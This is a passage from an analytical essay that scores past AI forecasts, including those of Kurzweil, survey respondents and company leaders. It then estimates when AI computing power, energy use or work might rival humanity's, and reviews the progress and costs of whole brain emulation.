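The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Both researchers accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field.

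| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. People who work on AGI chose a date 10 to 25 years ahead twice as often as other AI researchers did, which is what we would expect if people who think AGI is near are the most likely to work on it. We can't tell from the table which group is more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future. The forecasts also don't represent AI research as a whole. In what seems to be largely the same collection, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

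### Two ways to score Kurzweil

Kurzweil's record is unusually easy to test, because two of the years he described in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 2009 and 2019, have passed. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By his own account, 86% were correct or nearly so.

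In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the same chapter into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to judge them. Of their verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, with 30% true and 57% false.

The different counts explain little of the disagreement. Even if all 25 of Armstrong's extra predictions had failed, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of 172. Most of the gap must come from how generously the judges read the text. Kurzweil marked a prediction as "essentially correct" if he thought it was only a few years from coming true, because he had predicted decades, not exact years. He also read his own words broadly. He counted his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery as true, partly because people carried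 music players in their shirt pockets or pinned them to their blouses. He also counted cameras and MP3 players as computers to defend his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards.

Armstrong's method has its own problems. Kurzweil predicted that cars would use "intelligent roads" for long journeys but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil a point for predicting that local roads would not change. Separate predictions can also fail together if they depend on the same technology. Still, the volunteers had less reason to be lenient than Kurzweil did. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* notes that the credibility of his vision underpinned his businesses, including Singularity University, which he co-founded and which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training.

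Armstrong later had 34 volunteers judge 105 predictions Kurzweil had made for 2019, which did much worse than those for 2009. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide about the rest. Many of the failures involved virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. His predictions about software, such as speech recognition and automatic translation, did better, although several came true only shortly before the deadline.

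### AI researchers and their milestones

AI Impacts' respondents have also forecast many milestones narrower than HLMI, some of which AI has now reached. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 2016 and 2022 surveys against events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. Of the milestones that could be scored, they dated six too early and six too late, and they correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Their one serious miss was the video game Angry Birds, which they were 90% sure AI would master by then.

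The 2022 respondents forecast badly. AI had reached nine of their 32 milestones by the time Alexander scored the forecasts, all earlier than expected. It had reached several before the survey, including beating champions at poker, which an AI had done in 2019 but respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected these to take four to ten years.

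Alexander's score of nine early and none late is too harsh. The earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so in 2023 no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic. A fairer test counts the milestones that arrived when respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If the forecasts were well calibrated, this would be expected for about three of the 32 milestones at most, but it happened for eight. The respondents' forecasts were too late, but by less than Alexander's score suggests.

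Alexander suspects that people pick a wait that sounds reasonable and pay little attention to the current year. Someone who always answers "six years" will seem accurate whenever that happens to be right. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if respondents had kept the wait the same.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Forecasts about mathematics missed by much more. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median respondent to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The example given was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize.

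On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It said thousands of agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Levent Alpoge of Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. In October the company released findings on 377 more problems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*.

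As of late October, mathematicians had not formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd says validation could take several years. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is better supported because Anthropic has a version that a computer can check. But Alpoge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude, so a strict judge could say that AI has not yet solved such a problem alone.

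Even on that strict reading, 2054 looks far too late. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points, which the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called arguably the best-known problem in its field. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer than the AI researchers, partly because their question was easier. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

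These results don't yet show that AI can do a mathematician's whole job. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become better "very shortly" at everything professional mathematicians now do. But many of the other mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed found it helpful only in limited ways. Twenty-five Fields medallists wrote in September that solving problems is a means to understanding, which is the real goal.

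### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Several groups have forecast numbers that anyone can check within a year or two. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people, recruited mostly online, forecast AI progress by the end of 2025. Most were early in their AI careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The table combines their results with those of the institute's panel and the *AI 2027* scenario. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

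| Measure and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 online forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 421 online forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 421 online forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 online forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
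| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The online forecasters predicted benchmarks well but underestimated revenue, partly because they started from an out-of-date figure of $4.7 billion. Starting from the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would still have left them too low, since tripling it gives only $19.2 billion and revenue grew 4.8-fold. They also overestimated how worried the public would be, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

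The panel's record on time horizons is worse than it appears in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question when the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and METR published the figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median superforecaster expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have passed eight hours around September 2026.

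Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members, but he still underestimated it. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% at the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. He blames his errors partly on doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise, since with exponential progress, going from 10% to 20% takes only as long as going from 2% to 4%.

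The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts Todd considered. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that speed, it would arrive after 26 to 33 months, between about June 2027 and January 2028. But the estimate is a self-assessment and covers only the scenario's early part so far. The later part depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the scenario's accuracy on revenue or benchmarks does little to test.

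### What company leaders said

Heads of AI companies have made some of the boldest forecasts. The table lists statements by four of them. Elon Musk of xAI made his in interviews with the New York Times and the head of Norway's oil fund, and at the Davos forum. Sam Altman of OpenAI published his on his blog. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his in a statement on the Paris AI summit and at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made his on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

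| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | Mid-2025 | Wrong |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026 | Wrong |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 | Pending |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2035 | Pending |
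| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Late, except perhaps in coding |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive | 2026 | Right, at least in mathematics |
| Amodei, February 2025 | AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030 | 2030 | Pending |
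| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Late |
| Hassabis, April 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Pending |

All four lead companies that benefit when investors, customers and recruits believe powerful AI is near. They also see unreleased models, so their forecasts may contain real information as well as salesmanship. Todd found that company leaders were almost the only group whose recent forecasts were too optimistic, and theirs were only slightly so. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". This fits Amodei's forecast about code fairly well. Karpathy, for example, began leaving most of his code to agents about three months after Amodei's deadline.

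The rule works less well for general intelligence. Two of the three dates Musk gave for AI smarter than people have passed, yet in November 2026 models still failed at some of the METR staff's ordinary work. Most of the pending forecasts are about general intelligence, and several include the word "possibly", which would make them hard to score as wrong.

### From two years to a hundred

The founders of AI predicted human-level machines decades ahead, and their dates were much too early. Recent forecasters have mostly predicted test scores and sales a year or two ahead, and they expected slower progress than occurred. Neither error can reliably be used to adjust the AGI dates that surveys and panels give, such as 2042 or 2050, because those forecasts are long-range, like the founders', but were made by people who have seen recent systems.

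The recent record also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast for December 2026 that was too low can be proved wrong by October, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd admits that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Many of the misses also have the same cause. Anyone who underestimated how fast models would learn to reason was bound to be wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together, so these are closer to one error than three. The forecasts for the end of 2025, which have all come due, had more mixed results.

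Skill at these questions also doesn't show who is right about AGI. In the online survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks no better than people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much a high score matters.

Most forecasters were right about the wider economy. Todd notes that they expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it has had none. AI revenue has been surprisingly high, but $100 billion a year is still less than a thousandth of the world's output. Someone who had moved every forecast earlier to match the faster progress on benchmarks would have been wrong about jobs.

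The panel behind the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence concluded in 2026 that few people had predicted the present state of AI even five years earlier. The panel expects equally large surprises in the next five years if the pace continues (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

No AI forecast covering a whole century can be scored yet, because the field is only about seventy years old. In 1959 Good thought it "odds on" that somebody would build a really useful artificial brain within a hundred years, and his forecast will be one of the first to reach its deadline, in 2059. Kurzweil's predictions for 2099 will reach theirs forty years later. Armstrong's volunteers judged 42% of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true at a range of ten years and 24% at twenty, and his chapter on 2099 looks five times as far ahead as his chapter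 on 2019.

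## How could the human share of intelligence be measured?

Judging Kurzweil's chapter on 2099 will require deciding what to count. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about half a percent of the computing power of all human brains, using a mid-range estimate of the brain's computing power. Running those chips at full speed would have drawn almost a fifth as much power as the brains use. People either outnumbered AIs by millions to one or were already a small minority, depending on what counts as one AI.

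### Counting heads

United Nations demographers expect the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to a summary of their 2024 revision by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Humans would then be a tenth of all minds if there were about 92 billion others (9 × 10.2 billion). If the forecast is off by two billion people in either direction, that number becomes 74 or 110 billion, a small uncertainty compared with how uncertain the number of software minds is.

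Counting people is easy because each body has one brain and one set of memories, and they stay together for life. Software doesn't tie one set of memories to one piece of hardware. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, starts from the fact that clusters of chips running language models often interweave the computations for many chats. A model writes its reply one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's billions of connections from memory. Doing this for a single user would leave most of the chips' computing capacity unused, so the software gathers perhaps a hundred conversations and works out the next token of each in one pass. Large models also don't fit on one chip, so several chips share the work for every conversation.

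Conversations therefore share chips. Shiller points out that even if the computation behind one reply would produce a conscious mind when run alone, it isn't clear how to interpret that computation when it is interwoven with others. A batch of a hundred conversations might contain a hundred minds, one mind or none.

Even someone sure that AI systems have minds would have to choose a unit of measurement. The numbers below are rough, and most depend on assumptions explained after the table.

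| What counts as one AI mind | Number in 2026 | People as a share of all minds |
|---|---|---|
| A widely used model | Perhaps a thousand | Practically 100% |
| A running copy of a model | About a million | 99.98% |
| A conversation in progress at Google | Up to 25 million | 99.7% |
| Any ChatGPT conversation begun that year | About 100 billion | 7% |
| A character that a model plays | From one to more than the number of conversations | Anything |

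The figure for running copies assumes that about 20 million chips all run language models, with sixteen chips to a copy. The figure for conversations in progress is based on Google's token traffic. The newsletter *There Will Never Be Enough Compute* reports that Google's systems process 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion a second. If each conversation takes 50 tokens a second, about 25 million conversations are in progress at once. The true number is probably lower, because models also read many tokens in bulk.

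ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If each user starts two conversations a week and each conversation counts as a mind, that makes 104 billion minds a year, more than the 92 billion that would make humans a tenth of all minds in 2100. But if the average conversation lasts ten minutes, only about two million are in progress at any moment, and this is the figure to compare with the number of people alive today. The operator could also double the yearly total, without any extra thinking by the AI, by ending every conversation halfway and opening a new one.

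Characters are the hardest unit to count. The same helpful assistant appears in a billion people's chats and could count as one character, but a user can also have the model play several characters in a single chat, such as all the suspects in a murder mystery.

### Adding up computing power

Measuring intelligence by computing power avoids having to decide what counts as one AI, because operations per second can be added up however the software divides them. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a brain, the 8.2 billion people alive now have a total of 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second.

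Epoch AI converts AI chips of all kinds into equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. The H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵, so on paper it has the computing power of two brains. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together, these chips can perform 4 × 10²² operations per second, and there is one H100 equivalent for every 410 people. Matching all human brains would take one for every two people.

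If AI computing grows by a factor of g each year and brains now have R times as much, the two totals will be equal after

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

years. Here R is 8.2 × 10²⁴ / 4 × 10²², or 205. The stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and at that pace parity comes after ln(205) / ln(3), or 4.8 years, in late 2030. Growth has since been a little slower. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and if the total grows at the same rate, parity comes in autumn 2031.

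The table gives the date of parity for other estimates of the brain.

| FLOP per second for one brain | Threefold growth a year | 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³, bottom of Carlsmith's main range | Summer 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| 10¹⁴, Moravec | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 10¹⁵, Carlsmith's central figure | Late 2030 | Autumn 2031 |
| 10¹⁶, Kurzweil (2005) | End of 2032 | Spring 2034 |
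| 10¹⁷, top of Carlsmith's main range | Early 2035 | Autumn 2036 |

Carlsmith's main range for the computing power needed to match a human brain spans a factor of 10,000. If the total computing power of AI chips triples each year, the date when it overtakes that of all human brains shifts by ln(10⁴) / ln(3), or 8.4 years, from one end of the range to the other. By the lowest estimate, this happened during 2026.

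Uncertainty about the chips matters much less. Epoch AI bases its estimates mainly on company accounts and sales reports, and most could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would shift the date of parity by about four months. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 had not yet been installed. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, which delays parity by up to six months. Chips also run below their peak speed. If they run at a third of it, parity comes a year later with threefold annual growth. The count leaves out phones, ordinary computers and chips from smaller makers, and including them would make parity earlier.

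The growth rate is the weakest assumption after the brain estimate. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI doubts it can keep rising this fast unless AI transforms the economy. Suppose the capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold until the end of 2027, and that spending then stays flat while chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past. Parity would then come in about 2037, six years later than if growth had continued.

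Humans would be a small minority, with less than a tenth of the combined total, once AI had more than nine times as much computing power as all human brains. AI would reach that point two years after parity if its computing power tripled each year, or about eight years after parity if spending stayed flat after 2027. If computing power were the same as intelligence, and a brain ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, humans would be a small minority by the end of 2032 at the faster pace and by about 2045 at the slower one, both long before 2099.

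### Why computing power isn't intelligence

Much of the world's AI hardware does nothing that most people would call thinking, but a measure based on total hardware counts a chip that recommends videos the same as one that helps prove a theorem. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together probably used less than half of the world's AI hardware at the end of 2025. Some of the rest was used to choose what people saw on social media. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's AI computing went to ranking posts and advertisements.

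The amount of useful work that each unit of computing can do also keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that continued for five years, the same chips would do about 17 times as much agent work, but a comparison of raw operations would not show the increase.

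Counting neurons or operations leaves out how neurons are organised, which is what makes human brains intelligent. Ecologists estimate that the world's soils contain some 4 × 10²⁰ nematode worms, each with a few hundred neurons. Together they have well over a hundred times as many neurons as all humans, but nobody concludes that humans are a small minority of the intelligence on Earth.

We also can't tell from total computing power how many minds there are, if any, because the same cluster could run one enormous model or a million small ones at the same total speed. Computing power limits what AI can do, so it is useful to know when machines will have as much of it as human brains. But machines could surpass humanity's intelligence with much less computing power than brains have, or still fall short with much more.

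### Comparing energy

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion of them use about 164 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full capacity would take about 30 gigawatts. According to Ostrovsky, the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. At that rate, AI chips would need as much power as all human brains by about mid-2028.

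This comparison favours the machines, because the 30 gigawatts include cooling, networking and other overheads, while the 164 gigawatts leave out the rest of the human body. The chips alone use 12 gigawatts, and would match human brains alone in autumn 2029. If we count the whole person, at about 100 watts each, humanity uses 820 gigawatts, which data centres with all their overheads would reach in autumn 2030. Sam Altman also pointed to human overheads in February 2026, when he responded to questions about ChatGPT's use of water and electricity by arguing that humans need a lot of resources too (Fortune, 2026).

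Annual doubling may not last that long. The research site Our World in Data describes a scenario in which data centres use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI. AI would then use an average of roughly 50 to 60 gigawatts, a third of what human brains use. Ostrovsky, extending recent trends, estimates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

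Energy use can be metered, but it is a poor guide to intelligence because a wasteful machine scores higher than an efficient one. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain does about 37 times as much computing per watt as a data centre. If engineers halved the power that AI chips need, AI's share of energy use would shrink even though the chips did the same work.

### Measuring work and control

The share of the world's intellectual work that AI does would come much closer to what people mean by the human share of intelligence. This work could be measured by the time skilled people would have needed to do it, as METR already does for its test tasks. To apply this measure to the whole economy, researchers would need to record what AI systems produce, estimate how long people would have taken to produce it, and subtract the time people spend checking and correcting it.

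Google processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, but little is known about how many tokens AI needs to do a day of human work. If it needs ten million, Google's systems do the work of about 15 million full-time employees. If it needs one million, they do the work of 150 million. Some 3.5 billion people have jobs, so Google's AI would do between 0.4% and 4% of the combined work of humans and Google's AI. Both figures are generous because they include every token as work, even those used for leisure, such as translating menus or summarising search results for people on holiday.

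Researchers would also have to decide how to count work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If an AI writes fifty versions of an advertisement, each of which would take a person a day, and the manager uses one, researchers could credit the AI with fifty days' work or one. AI's share could be many times larger if they count all output rather than only the output somebody used.

A narrower measure is how often scientific papers acknowledge using AI. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25% of new mathematics papers on one large preprint site did so, up from 4% in April, and that 6% of the new papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using a language model. These figures depend on authors' honesty, and they count papers rather than the share of the work done by AI. The 25% counts a paper whose author used AI to tidy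 up the English the same as one in which AI found the proof.

Measuring control requires different data. Researchers would list important decisions, such as who gets a loan or which patient has surgery first, weight them by what is at stake, and record who made each one and whether anybody could reverse it. Counting how often people overrule an AI isn't enough, because if a bank's staff approve all of the AI's recommendations, the AI may always be right or the staff may have stopped reading them. To find out, the bank could insert some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many the staff catch.

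It also matters who can turn off the machines. At the end of 2025, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rented theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If these owners kept control of the chips, most of humanity might have little say, but that would be because other people owned the chips.

### The claims of Altman and Musk

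In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them. This forecast was conditional on OpenAI being right that early superintelligence may be only a couple of years away. New Kerala (2026) includes his opening words, "If we are right", but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* omits them when quoting the sentence.

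Judged by computing power, Altman's date is probably too early. If the stock of chips triples every year from the end of 2025, it will be equivalent to 540 million H100s by the end of 2028. That is about 13% of the computing power of all human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, or 12% of the combined total. To reach half the combined total by then, AI computing would have to grow 5.9-fold a year for three years. Epoch AI reports roughly that rate for newly added capacity in 2023, during the first rush for H100s, but growth has been much slower since. Altman would also be right if a brain's computing power is equivalent to less than about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Moravec's estimate is just below that, and Carlsmith's range includes values that low.

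AI's share looks larger when measured by energy. If the power needs of data centres double every year, they will reach 240 gigawatts by the end of 2028, well above the 164 gigawatts that human brains use. Measuring by work done could give almost any answer. If the output of Google's systems grew 4.6-fold a year, like the world's capacity for running agents, the earlier calculation would give the equivalent of 0.7 to 7 billion full-time workers by the end of 2028. But that assumes AI could do every kind of intellectual work, and in late 2026 it still failed at much of it.

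Altman didn't define intellectual capacity, so at the end of 2028 he could cite electricity as evidence for his claim, and his critics could cite computing power as evidence against it. The claim is even harder to judge because it applies only if OpenAI builds a superintelligence, in which case the amount of hardware may matter much less than what the superintelligence can do.

Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI would probably be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. At Carlsmith's central estimate, AI chips would match the computing power of all human brains in those years if growth stays between 2.5-fold and threefold. This would support Musk's claim only if AI software got as much intelligence out of each operation as a brain does, and there is no established way to measure that.

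It is also unclear what it means for AI to be smarter than everyone together. People's abilities can't simply be added up, because most people are thinking about their own affairs, often the same ones as their neighbours, and what humanity achieves collectively depends on how well people divide up work and pass on what they learn. A fairer test would compare results, such as whether AI systems working without people made a larger number of important discoveries in a year than all human researchers working without AI. Mathematics would be the easiest field to test, because computers can check the proofs, though mathematicians would still have to agree on which theorems were important.

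## Could software copies of human minds outnumber people by 2099?

Kurzweil's claim is about human minds running as software, so it depends on whether anyone can copy a human brain into a computer. Researchers call this whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. They have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but no published model does everything a fly does. One of the most specific recent forecasts puts the first emulation of a human brain in the late 2040s, with an error margin extending almost to 2099.

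Once one emulation existed, people could copy it like any other file, and the number of copies would depend on chips and electricity. Roughly 90 billion emulations would make biological humans a tenth of all minds. Running that many on 2025 chips, with a fairly simple model of the brain, would use thousands of times as much energy as the whole world does now.

### How to copy a brain

The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University. Slightly simplified, it has five steps:

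1. Preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph every slice through a microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. Trace every neuron through the images and record where it connects to others.
3. Work out how each cell and connection behaves, such as how strongly one neuron excites the next.
4. Run the resulting model on a computer and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.
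5. Check that it acts like the original.

Engineers could, in principle, copy a human brain in software without understanding how it produces thought. They would need to know its parts, how those parts connect, and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours.

The plan rests on an assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, that below some level of detail the brain's workings make no difference to what it does. Computers have such a level, because a program runs the same way whatever individual electrons do, but turbulent water doesn't. Most people at the workshop thought the right level for a brain lay somewhere between a network of simple neurons that fire or don't fire and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of every cell. By the roadmap's estimates, the chemical model needs ten million times as much computing as the simple network.

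An emulation also differs from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something. An emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

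### How far each step has come

Scanning and tracing have advanced the most. Researchers have reconstructed the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The mouse sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections but makes up 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

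Checking is slow because people have to correct the places where tracing software has split one neuron in two or joined two together. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a person takes 20 to 30 minutes to correct a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more to correct a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, correcting a mouse's 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million years of full-time work. Google's PATHFINDER program cuts the human work by a factor of about 80, which still leaves more than 17,000 years for one mouse. Other groups hope to remove most of the remaining work by dyeing each neuron a different colour.

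The third step is much further behind. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. When experimenters later stimulated neurons in the worm's head and watched the others respond, the signals often took routes the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Modellers therefore need recordings from living brains as well, but even the best recordings of the worm cover only about half its neurons.

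Making a complete recording of a human brain looks infeasible this century. Schons estimates that it would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best method today measures a million neurons about 20 times a second, which is 860,000 times too slow. Recording speed rose about a thousandfold in the past forty years, and at that pace the gap would close in about 2105.

So a human emulation before 2099 will probably require researchers to infer how neurons behave from how they look. Some evidence suggests they can. In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a connection reliably predicts its strength. Researchers have also recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then imaged the same animal's brain to map its wiring. Comparing the two should show how much of the activity follows from the structure.

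Computers can already run a crude model with as many neurons as a human brain, but the model isn't a copy of a brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of natural speed. MRI can't show single cells, so they extrapolated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain. They gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

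The best-known simulated animal is more faithful and much smaller. It is a 2024 model from the University of California, Berkeley, that uses the fruit fly's real wiring. When the researchers sent sugar signals into its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a feeding fly. The model also reproduced grooming. But the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere, and the model can't fly, court or learn. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a harder test, in which researchers train an animal, scan it and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Passing that test would be far better evidence than feeding, which all flies do, because the memory would be specific to the scanned animal.

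### From a fly to a person

The table shows how much larger the task becomes. The data column is for images fine enough to trace every neuron. The costs and dates are Schons's rough estimates for a first convincing emulation.

| Brain | Neurons | Volume | Scan data | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | About 80 terabytes | $100 million | 2029 to 2034 |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 450 mm³ | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | $1 billion | 2030s |
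| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million mm³ | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Each date depends on success with the smaller brain before it. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He doubts that AI will shorten the wait by much, because the slowest work involves handling tissue, and its speed is limited by chemical processes.

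Other forecasts are similar but not independent. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists expect human brain emulation to happen, probably in a few decades. One of the institute's scientists helped write the 2025 report that Schons led. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before mid-century if it needed no more detail than a model of each neuron's electrical behaviour. They based that date on the price of computing, which is no longer the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) ranks the lack of good experimental data first.

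Even if brain emulation succeeds in the 2040s, it might not produce what Kurzweil described. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a human but not like anyone in particular. Copying a specific person, with their memories, would be a further step.

Moving most people into software would also be extremely expensive. Extrapolating from current methods, Schons estimates that the wiring diagram of a first human brain would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each. His lower figure for a whole emulation therefore assumes that scanning gets cheaper. At $10 billion a scan, moving ten billion people into software would cost about a million times the world's annual output. The price would have to fall enormously for most people to become software, but not for a few hundred people to be scanned and copied billions of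 times each.

### Hanson's argument that copies would multiply

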